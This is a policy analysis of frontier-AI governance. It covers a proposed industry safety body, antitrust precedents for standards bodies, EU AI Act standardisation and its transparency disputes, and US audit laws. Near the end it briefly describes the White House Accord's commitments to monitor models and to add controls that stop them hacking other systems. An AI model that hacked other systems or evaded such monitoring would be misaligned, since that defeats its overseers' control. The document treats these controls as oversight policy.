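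As the reports describe it, SAFA would be a private body like FINRA but without the features that give FINRA its authority. No developer would have to join, and an expelled developer could keep selling its model. No public regulator would approve SAFA's rules or hear appeals, and there is no known requirement that most of its board members be outsiders. Hassabis's original version was much closer to FINRA because it included federal oversight and would eventually have made the tests mandatory. The criticism of FINRA therefore applies more strongly to the companies' plan than to his.

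Testing AI models also differs from supervising brokers. A FINRA examiner can compare a broker's records with rules that have existed for decades, but an AI tester may not know how to measure the danger. Nguyen and colleagues add that tests of a powerful model could produce national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations do not. A body with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for spies.

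### What coalitions do well and badly

Speed is the strongest argument for a coalition. Hassabis wanted the tests updated about every quarter at first. A handful of companies that already understand the models could plausibly manage that, but a formal international committee would find it very difficult. Formal standards work also requires some agreement about the subject, and *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) describes significant ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom. A coalition can try something and replace it if it does not work.

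Coalitions can also draw on developers' inside knowledge. An outside committee could spend months working out something that an engineer at a developer already knows. Companies may also be willing to tell competitors, under a confidentiality agreement, about findings they would never publish. If one developer discovers that a trick defeats its biological safeguards and tells its rivals, they can check their own models before criminals hear about it.

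But people outside the coalition cannot tell how often this happens, or whether members also agree in private to keep an embarrassing problem quiet. The case for confidential sharing would be much stronger if coalitions regularly published how many problems members had reported and how many they had fixed, which they could do without revealing the details.

The main objection is that companies will write lenient rules for themselves. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable". Nguyen and colleagues are more hopeful but compare developers that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid for credit ratings on their own products before the 2008 financial crisis. They recommend separating the jobs that SAFA might combine. Funders outside the AI industry would pay for the definitions of "safe" and "tested", industry would pay for shared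 testing tools through a body such as MLCommons, and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. This looks like a better design than relying on the composition of a single board, but it would take longer to set up, and someone would have to find the outside money.

Even lenient rules can create high barriers to entry. Axios points out that a large developer can afford lawyers and security teams and can wait a month, while a startup may not be able to. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so its complaint is self-interested too, but Gomez was right to ask who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

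Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would answer part of this, because most startups would not have to submit anything. It would help a small company less once its model could compete with the leaders, because the company would face the costs just as it became a threat to them. Hassabis also wanted developers to fix critical vulnerabilities after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do that, but an open-model developer cannot repair every copy that people have downloaded. A rule against releasing the weights might be justified if the danger were great enough, but it would also benefit the closed developers who helped to write it.

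Finally, a voluntary body can take the place of law. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. Like the voluntary White House Accord, SAFA could give politicians a reason to wait, although it did not displace the federal plan, which had already stalled. Kahn suspects that such a body may be the closest thing to regulation the United States can get under the current administration. If so, it makes sense for now to compare SAFA with having no common rules at all. That argument will weaken if SAFA is still voluntary when a government or Congress is ready to act.

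### The antitrust limits

Gomez's word "cartel" raises an antitrust issue. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a standard is an agreement, often among competitors. Courts usually accept standards that help buyers or improve safety. Two Supreme Court cases show what can go wrong inside a standards body and who can be held liable.

The first concerned the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler code was law in most American states. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. A smaller competitor, Hydrolevel, developed one with a time delay and in 1971 won over an important customer.

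John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as its procedures required, and he drafted the answer without input from Hydrolevel or the full subcommittee. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead and signed by an ASME employee, suggested that a time delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

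Hydrolevel sued, and ASME argued that it should not be liable for volunteers who had misused its name without its approval and for someone else's benefit. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. It held that a standards body is liable under antitrust law when its agents act with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably believe they are acting for the body. The Court reasoned that ASME had great power over other people's businesses and was best placed to prevent abuse of that power, and that the prospect of paying damages would encourage it to do so.

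In the second case, competitors took control of a vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. In 1980 the association considered a proposal from Indian Head, a manufacturer of plastic conduit, to allow plastic as well. A specialist panel had approved the proposal, which then needed a majority at the association's annual meeting.

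Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met other steel companies to plan the proposal's defeat. Together they recruited 230 new members and paid for them to attend. The recruits included sales agents, employees from divisions with no connection to electrical products and one sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies to tell them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

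Allied Tube relied on the established principle that companies may lobby a government together, even for a law that harms a competitor. It argued that influencing the code counted as lobbying because governments routinely adopted the code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. The Court reasoned that the association was a private body whose members included companies with an economic interest in the result, and that no public authority had given it the power to make law. Allied Tube could have tried to persuade the members with evidence about the dangers of plastic, but because it packed the meeting instead, it was not immune from liability for the harm that the resulting standard did to Indian Head in the market.

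Both cases leave competitors free to set safety standards together. In *Allied Tube* the Court said that such standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures stop interested members from biasing the result. At SAFA, an employee of one developer should therefore not decide alone, as Hardin did for boilers, whether a rival's safeguards comply. Three companies should also not control the vote on which benchmarks make a competitor's model "frontier", particularly if customers or governments later insist on SAFA's approval. Competing evaluators should be careful about agreeing to refuse work on certain terms, because that could look like a boycott.

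Hassabis suggested that the body he proposed might coordinate a joint slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. This would be much riskier legally than a testing standard, because companies that agree to delay better products are restricting competition directly, and good intentions may not be a legal defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

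Government supervision could change the legal position. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed stock exchanges to fix commission rates, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A federally supervised AI body might have received similar protection if Congress had provided for it in law. SAFA's reported plan includes no such supervisor, so its founders would probably need new legislation before they could safely agree to slow down together.

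## Formal standards committees and the EU code of practice

In a formal standards committee, each country votes through its national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or the American National Standards Institute. A company therefore cannot win a vote by filling the room with recruits, as steel conduit makers did in 1980. Companies still have plenty of influence, because they employ many of the experts who write the drafts, and they sit on the national committees that decide how a country votes.

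Two committees do most of the formal standards work on AI. ISO and IEC set up SC 42, part of their joint committee on information technology, in 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. JTC 21 is writing the standards that the European Commission requested for the AI Act.

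### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC directives take a standard through six stages:

1. A national body or another authorised proposer suggests a project. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members (countries that have undertaken to work and vote on its projects) must approve, not counting those that abstain. In a large committee such as SC 42, at least five must also promise to supply experts.
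2. A working group writes the draft. National bodies nominate its members, who take part as individual experts and settle the text by discussion.
3. The committee's national bodies comment, and the working group responds to the comments. The draft moves on once there is consensus, which the directives define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can be enough.
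4. National bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to comment and vote on a nearly finished draft.
5. If the draft then changes in substance, they vote again over eight weeks. At this point they can accept or reject the text but can no longer edit it.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

CEN and CENELEC follow a similar process. In a note attached to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, they describe a public enquiry, which anyone can join through a national member, followed by a formal vote and ratification. National bodies must adopt the finished European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ISO and IEC do not require this of their members.

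### How a minority can block a standard

An ISO/IEC draft passes at stages 4 and 5 only if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

Suppose that 30 participating members and 10 other national bodies vote on a standard for testing AI agents:

| | For | Against | Share for |
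|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| Other national bodies | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| All votes | 29 | 11 | 72.5% |

With 29 votes for and 11 against, the draft passes the first test but fails the second, because 27.5% of the votes are against it. If one opponent abstained, the negative share would be 10 out of 39, or 25.6%, and the draft would still fail. If two abstained, it would be 9 out of 38, or 23.7%, and the draft would pass. The committee's leaders would have good reason to offer two opponents a change in the text.

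CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard only if at least 55% of the national bodies voting support it and their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Under a 2022 EU regulation, only national bodies from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area decide on standards that the Commission has requested. If all 29 of them voted, Germany, France and the Netherlands could block a standard that the other 26 supported, because these three countries have about 37% of the population. Germany and France alone could not, because they have only about 33%.

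A company would have to persuade several national committees to block a standard this way, and it is often much easier to influence the draft. National bodies vote on the whole text, so a country that dislikes one clause can only comment on it or vote against the entire standard. Suppose an expert persuades a working group to add "where technically feasible" to a requirement to test for bias. At the vote, a country that wants those words removed would have to help defeat a standard it otherwise supports, and most would probably let the clause stand. The people who attend the drafting meetings therefore have a lot of influence, even though none of them has a vote there.

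### What a harmonised standard does in law

European standards usually have no special legal effect. If the Commission requests one to support a law, assesses it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of conformity. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, though the authorities can challenge this if a product turns out not to comply. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but they then have to make the case themselves.

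JTC 21's first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk AI systems who follow the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and border control. Article 17 concerns how a provider organises its work, so the presumption does not cover whether a particular system is accurate or secure. Standards for the articles that deal with accuracy and security are still to come.

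SC 42 already had a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled it inadequate for the AI Act. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that the standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage its own risks well and still leave a rejected job applicant unprotected.

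The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt, and a mineral in the rock swelled and damaged the building. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such material. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that it could do so because the standard was part of EU law, although a private body had written it. It pointed to the legal effects of citation and to the Commission's control over the process. But it held that the presumption of conformity did not bind a national court deciding whether the rock met the quality terms of a private contract.

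The second case was about free access to standards, which national bodies normally sell. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that the four standards were part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, because people should be able to read the rules that determine whether a product is presumed safe.

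The European Commission reads that judgment to mean that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. That reading seems to give the public a right of access to EN 18286, but not to the drafts, comments and minutes that would show how its text was decided.

### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21's list of members is not public, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify them. The group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that it found 143 people and sorted them by the interests they represented. Companies accounted for 54 and consultancies for 24, together 55% of the total. Civil society organisations accounted for 9%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four people each, and Amazon had two.

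The count is useful but incomplete. The European Commission, which could see the official list, replied that more than 200 experts were registered. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 that Corporate Europe Observatory identified, the corporate share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. The people it identified may also have been untypical, because experts who mention the committee on a public profile are easier to find. A head count also doesn't show how often each expert attended meetings or whose wording ended up in a draft.

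Still, the European Commission did not dispute the main finding at the time. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also said it held no official statistics.

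The two results may conflict less than they seem to. People who care about representation may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire, since the committee's task group on inclusiveness ran it. "Independents" could also include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would probably have counted on the corporate side. The public cannot check either explanation because the questionnaire's results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

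Consultants are a particular difficulty because their clients may be secret, so a count of experts by employer cannot detect when several of them work for the same company. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, also interviewed people about the committee. Several said that seemingly unconnected experts would back the same point and later turn out to be working for the same large technology company. The group chose the interviewees and did not name them in its announcement, so their accounts are weak evidence of how often this happens.

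Large companies also benefit from having offices in many countries, because they can argue for the same wording through several countries at once, while a small charity may struggle to follow one committee. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations. It also obtained membership information for the national committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands, where corporate interests held 56%, 50% and 58% of the places.

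Some of the balance comes from who leads the work. A representative of Small Business Standards, which speaks for small firms, convenes the working group on quality and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. However, the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process and gaps in skills still hold back organisations like these.

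The Commission also defends industry's role by saying that the committee needs people who know how AI systems work. This is a good reason to include developers but a poor one to conceal who employs them, because a committee can use an engineer's knowledge just as well if everyone knows who the engineer works for.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. In September 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission 13 questions, which are set out in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

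Anjinho started from the Commission's statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content CEN and CENELEC produced "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of standards work.

In February 2026 the European Commission acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting of standards. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. But the Commission maintained that the standards bodies should decide the technical content, as long as it matched the law.

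The Commission conceded less on openness. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations. Their code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal another person's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to inform the public about the committee's work, but it has to refer readers to their national body for details of any current project. The Commission argued that drafts have no legal effect and are not part of EU law, so under the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling there could be no overriding public interest in disclosing them. Since disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, the Commission concluded that it had to refuse.

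The argument goes further than the judgment. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. There could be a public interest in seeing how a rule is written before it takes effect, especially while it can still be changed.

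The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It objected that this would exclude every AI provider. That objection is fair, but requiring members to disclose their affiliations would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

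On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can embarrass an institution but cannot order it to act. The request came four months after JTC 21 finished its first standard, so any change will help outsiders only with later standards.

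### Delays, shortcuts and the Commission's alternative

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. When its officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Companies risked having to follow the law's high-risk rules from August 2026 without standards showing them how.

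On 23 October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without the separate formal vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Both measures save time by giving more power to the people who draft the standards. A smaller group can settle a text faster, but it represents fewer interests. Skipping the formal vote means national bodies may not vote again on changes made in response to the enquiry. Given the delays, the shortcuts may have been reasonable, but they made it more important for outsiders to know who was in the small group.

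Legislators then postponed the high-risk rules through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly to allow time for the standards (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Rules for uses such as employment and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A private committee's lateness thus helped delay these legal requirements by more than a year. The Commission did not accuse companies of stalling, and many of them probably wanted the standards soon. But a company that dislikes the law has less reason to hurry if it can expect legislators to wait.

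The Commission can also write the technical rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to adopt "common specifications" if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. This power can put pressure on a committee even if the Commission never uses it, because the experts could lose control of the text if they do not finish it.

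In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans to write its own rules, called common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance. Writing common specifications would probably have required many of the same experts who were drafting the standards, and the Commission had only a few officials assigned to JTC 21.

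In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. It would also create free public repositories for standards developed under EU law and place new transparency duties on the standards bodies. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to it. Even four years would be a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT had not been released four years before the proposal.

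Hennessy and Mügge (2026) argue in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has strong ways to steer private standards bodies, but that using them could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. National bodies and experts contribute on the understanding that consensus will decide the result, and some may stop if the Commission regularly overrules them. But the public has little reason to respect a consensus among people it cannot identify.

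### How the EU code was drafted

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The AI Act provided for a code of practice for those models, and the Commission organised its drafting very differently.

The EU's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to lead four working groups on the code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined when the work began on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each and wrote the next version themselves. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline and about nine months after work began. By comparison, the standard EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's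 first request.

The chairs could work faster because they did not need the participants' agreement. There were no national votes, and no participant could block a clause. The code therefore depended less on the companies that would sign it and more on the judgement of a few people the Commission had chosen. Publishing the drafts provided some protection. Critics could see that the third draft had moved large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, for example, and they protested at once. The public could not have followed a JTC 21 draft in this way.

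The drafts were open, but developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published an investigation that called the developers' access privileged. They complained that civil society groups could often do little more than post questions and vote for those posted by others.

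The Commission had announced the workshops from the start and promised to share minutes with the other participants. It reasoned that developers would have to carry out the code and knew what was practicable. This reasoning has some merit, because a commitment that no company can fulfil protects nobody. But a developer also has an interest in calling a costly measure impracticable, and people outside the workshop would find it harder to answer that claim with only the minutes. A joint session with independent engineers would have given the chairs the same information and a better chance of testing it.

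When a draft is weakened after such meetings, the meetings may not be the cause. Developers also sent written comments, governments had their own views, and the chairs could have changed their minds. The published drafts show what changed, but explaining the changes would require a record of who asked for each one and the chairs' reasons for making it.

Developers also had influence outside the workshops because each company could refuse to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The chairs knew this could happen, so they had to consider what the leading companies would accept, even though none of them had a vote.

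The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. It gives signatories no presumption of conformity, and they can rely on it only until a harmonised standard is available. If the Commission later asks for standards on general-purpose models, the code will be an obvious starting point. Developers could then argue about the same requirements again in a committee whose drafts are confidential.

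### NIST's zero drafts

The American standards agency, NIST, has tried to let more people contribute to the earliest stage of formal standard-setting. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are texts written before a formal committee begins work. NIST chooses a subject, publishes an outline, invites comments from anyone and develops as complete a draft as it can. It then offers the draft to a standards organisation, which can base a proposal on it.

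The early subjects included documenting models and datasets, and testing and evaluating AI systems. NIST published an outline on testing in July 2025. A university laboratory or a small company could comment by email without joining a national committee, paying a fee or sending someone to meetings for several years.

This addresses the right problem, since the wording of a first draft often survives into the final standard. It could also save a committee many months of drafting. But NIST decides which comments to accept, and a large company can afford to send more of them, with better evidence. Other countries may also object to starting from an American text, as the EU did with some international standards that did not fit its law.

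A zero draft has no formal status, and a committee that takes one up can rewrite it completely. In SC 42, it would need a two-thirds vote to become a project, and a working group would later go through the text in meetings closed to the public. People who commented at the start could compare the published standard with NIST's draft to see what had changed, but they might not find out who made the changes.

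## Laws, pledges and insurance that call for outside audits

A committee can publish a standard without anyone having to check that companies follow it. Companies usually hire an outside auditor because a law, a customer or an insurer demands it, or because they want to prevent such a demand. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires large developers to have an annual audit. California passed two laws on who may audit AI, and six companies promised the White House that they would work with an outside auditor. Insurers and corporate buyers could demand audits too, although there is less evidence that they do.

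Only the Illinois law forces any developer to have an audit:

| | Who must have an audit | What the auditor checks | Who chooses and pays | Main rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, which developers write themselves | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result |
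| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Risks, using methods that the auditor proposes to the state | Not specified, but the company may pay | The company may not control the auditor, and the fee cannot depend on the result |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody, but from 2029 auditors must register | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Not specified, but the company may pay | No interest likely to impair judgement, and no auditing of one's own work |
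| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The company | The auditor should be "independent", which the Accord does not define |

### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It requires some AI developers to have independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has this requirement. The audit rule applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

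The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The developer sets the framework's thresholds and safeguards, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak framework without having to judge whether it was weak. A company that loosens its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would have to publish a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would check compliance with the new version.

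*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the Act's text gives it a narrower scope. For example, the duty to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours is in another section.

Even a narrow audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. METR did not check this kind of compliance when it tested Claude Opus 5.5.

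The developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The ban on financial interests clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in its client, but it may not rule out one that also sells the client consulting services. The Act does not explicitly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, and it does not restrict an auditor's staff from taking jobs with the client. It relies more on disclosure, requiring the report to name the people involved and describe any conflicts of interest.

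Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material but must explain why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so the company initially decides what its regulator sees. If the attorney general sues, the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. The embarrassment of a published report that the company broke the law matters more than the fines.

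Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Act, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The X Radio reported that legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others. Clear terms also help a good auditor, so these changes don't show that the companies weakened the bill. A developer that already publishes a framework risks little from an audit against it, which may help explain the companies' support.

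Malackowski and Malackowski also complain that the Act requires an audit from a profession that does not yet exist. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were developed for company accounts, and frontier AI developers have no settled equivalent. The first audit firms, chosen by the developers they audit, will probably establish in practice what counts as a sufficient audit.

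### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or removing it. Applicants must show they have the expertise to assess AI risks, and they propose the benchmarks and methods they will use.

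The law lets a verifier charge market rates to the company it assesses. The agency must consider whether the verifier depends on the company for its operations or management, and whether it can reach conclusions free from the company's control. These checks address direct control better than they address the verifier's wish to keep a client. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help write the criteria for their own auditors. Including competitors may stop one company from dominating, but they could all prefer criteria that are easy to meet.

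SB 813 was once much stronger. The California Senate Rules Committee (2026) describes a version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, and lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. A later version, which the California Assembly analysed, also provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard". On 24 August, amendments removed the commission and the state's role in writing safety standards, and made clear that nobody has to hire a verifier. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed these changes the next day but still called the framework premature.

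The law still licenses auditors, but no company has to hire one, and no state safety standard backs the licence. The law gives companies one modest reason to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer could use a good report to argue that it had been careful.

AB 1405 does more to restrict auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit in California from January 2029 must register first. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That would include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not testing capabilities as METR does.

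Registration is not proof of competence. An auditor supplies its credentials, its procedures and a description of up to 500 words, and the state publishes these with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. The rules on conduct are more demanding:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
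- It may not audit a system or process that it materially helped to design or run.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit.
- The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.

The last rule was stricter in an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after finishing an audit. Under the final text, they can apply the next day, so an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to please the client even if nobody has mentioned one. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead, and the accountancy board, not the AI registry, investigates complaints against them.

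AB 1405 also requires the auditor to describe in its report any material gaps in its evidence or access, including those caused by the company withholding documents. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

California's criteria for verifiers are due on the day Illinois's audit rule takes effect, and California's registry does not open until a year later. Illinois does not require its auditors to have either kind of recognition, though developers could use it to show that they had chosen a competent firm.

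More rules seem likely. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia has ordered a study of how to license verifiers, and its legislators could consider a bill early in 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised on several of these bills, so it has reason to describe them as the foundation for third-party audits.

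Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and set standards for an adequate audit. Their report was due in November 2026, but no recommendations seem to have been made public by early December. Audit standards matter more to the two new laws than embedded evaluators do, because California can currently discipline an auditor more easily for a conflict of interest than for a shallow audit.

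Even a strong requirement can produce weak audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, believes strong legal requirements can prevent audits done only for appearance, but evaluators have told her they watch what they say because they want companies to invite them back. None of the three laws removes that worry, because the company still decides whom to hire next time.

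### The White House Accord and Congress

At the federal level, the main development was a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company undertook to do four things:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls to stop them from hacking into other systems;
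2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but does not commit the government to doing so.

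The signatories will meet to set standards and best practices themselves, and three of them may do some of this through SAFA. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the government did not appoint an auditor or choose a testing method.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not say who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and one might hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

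On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance.

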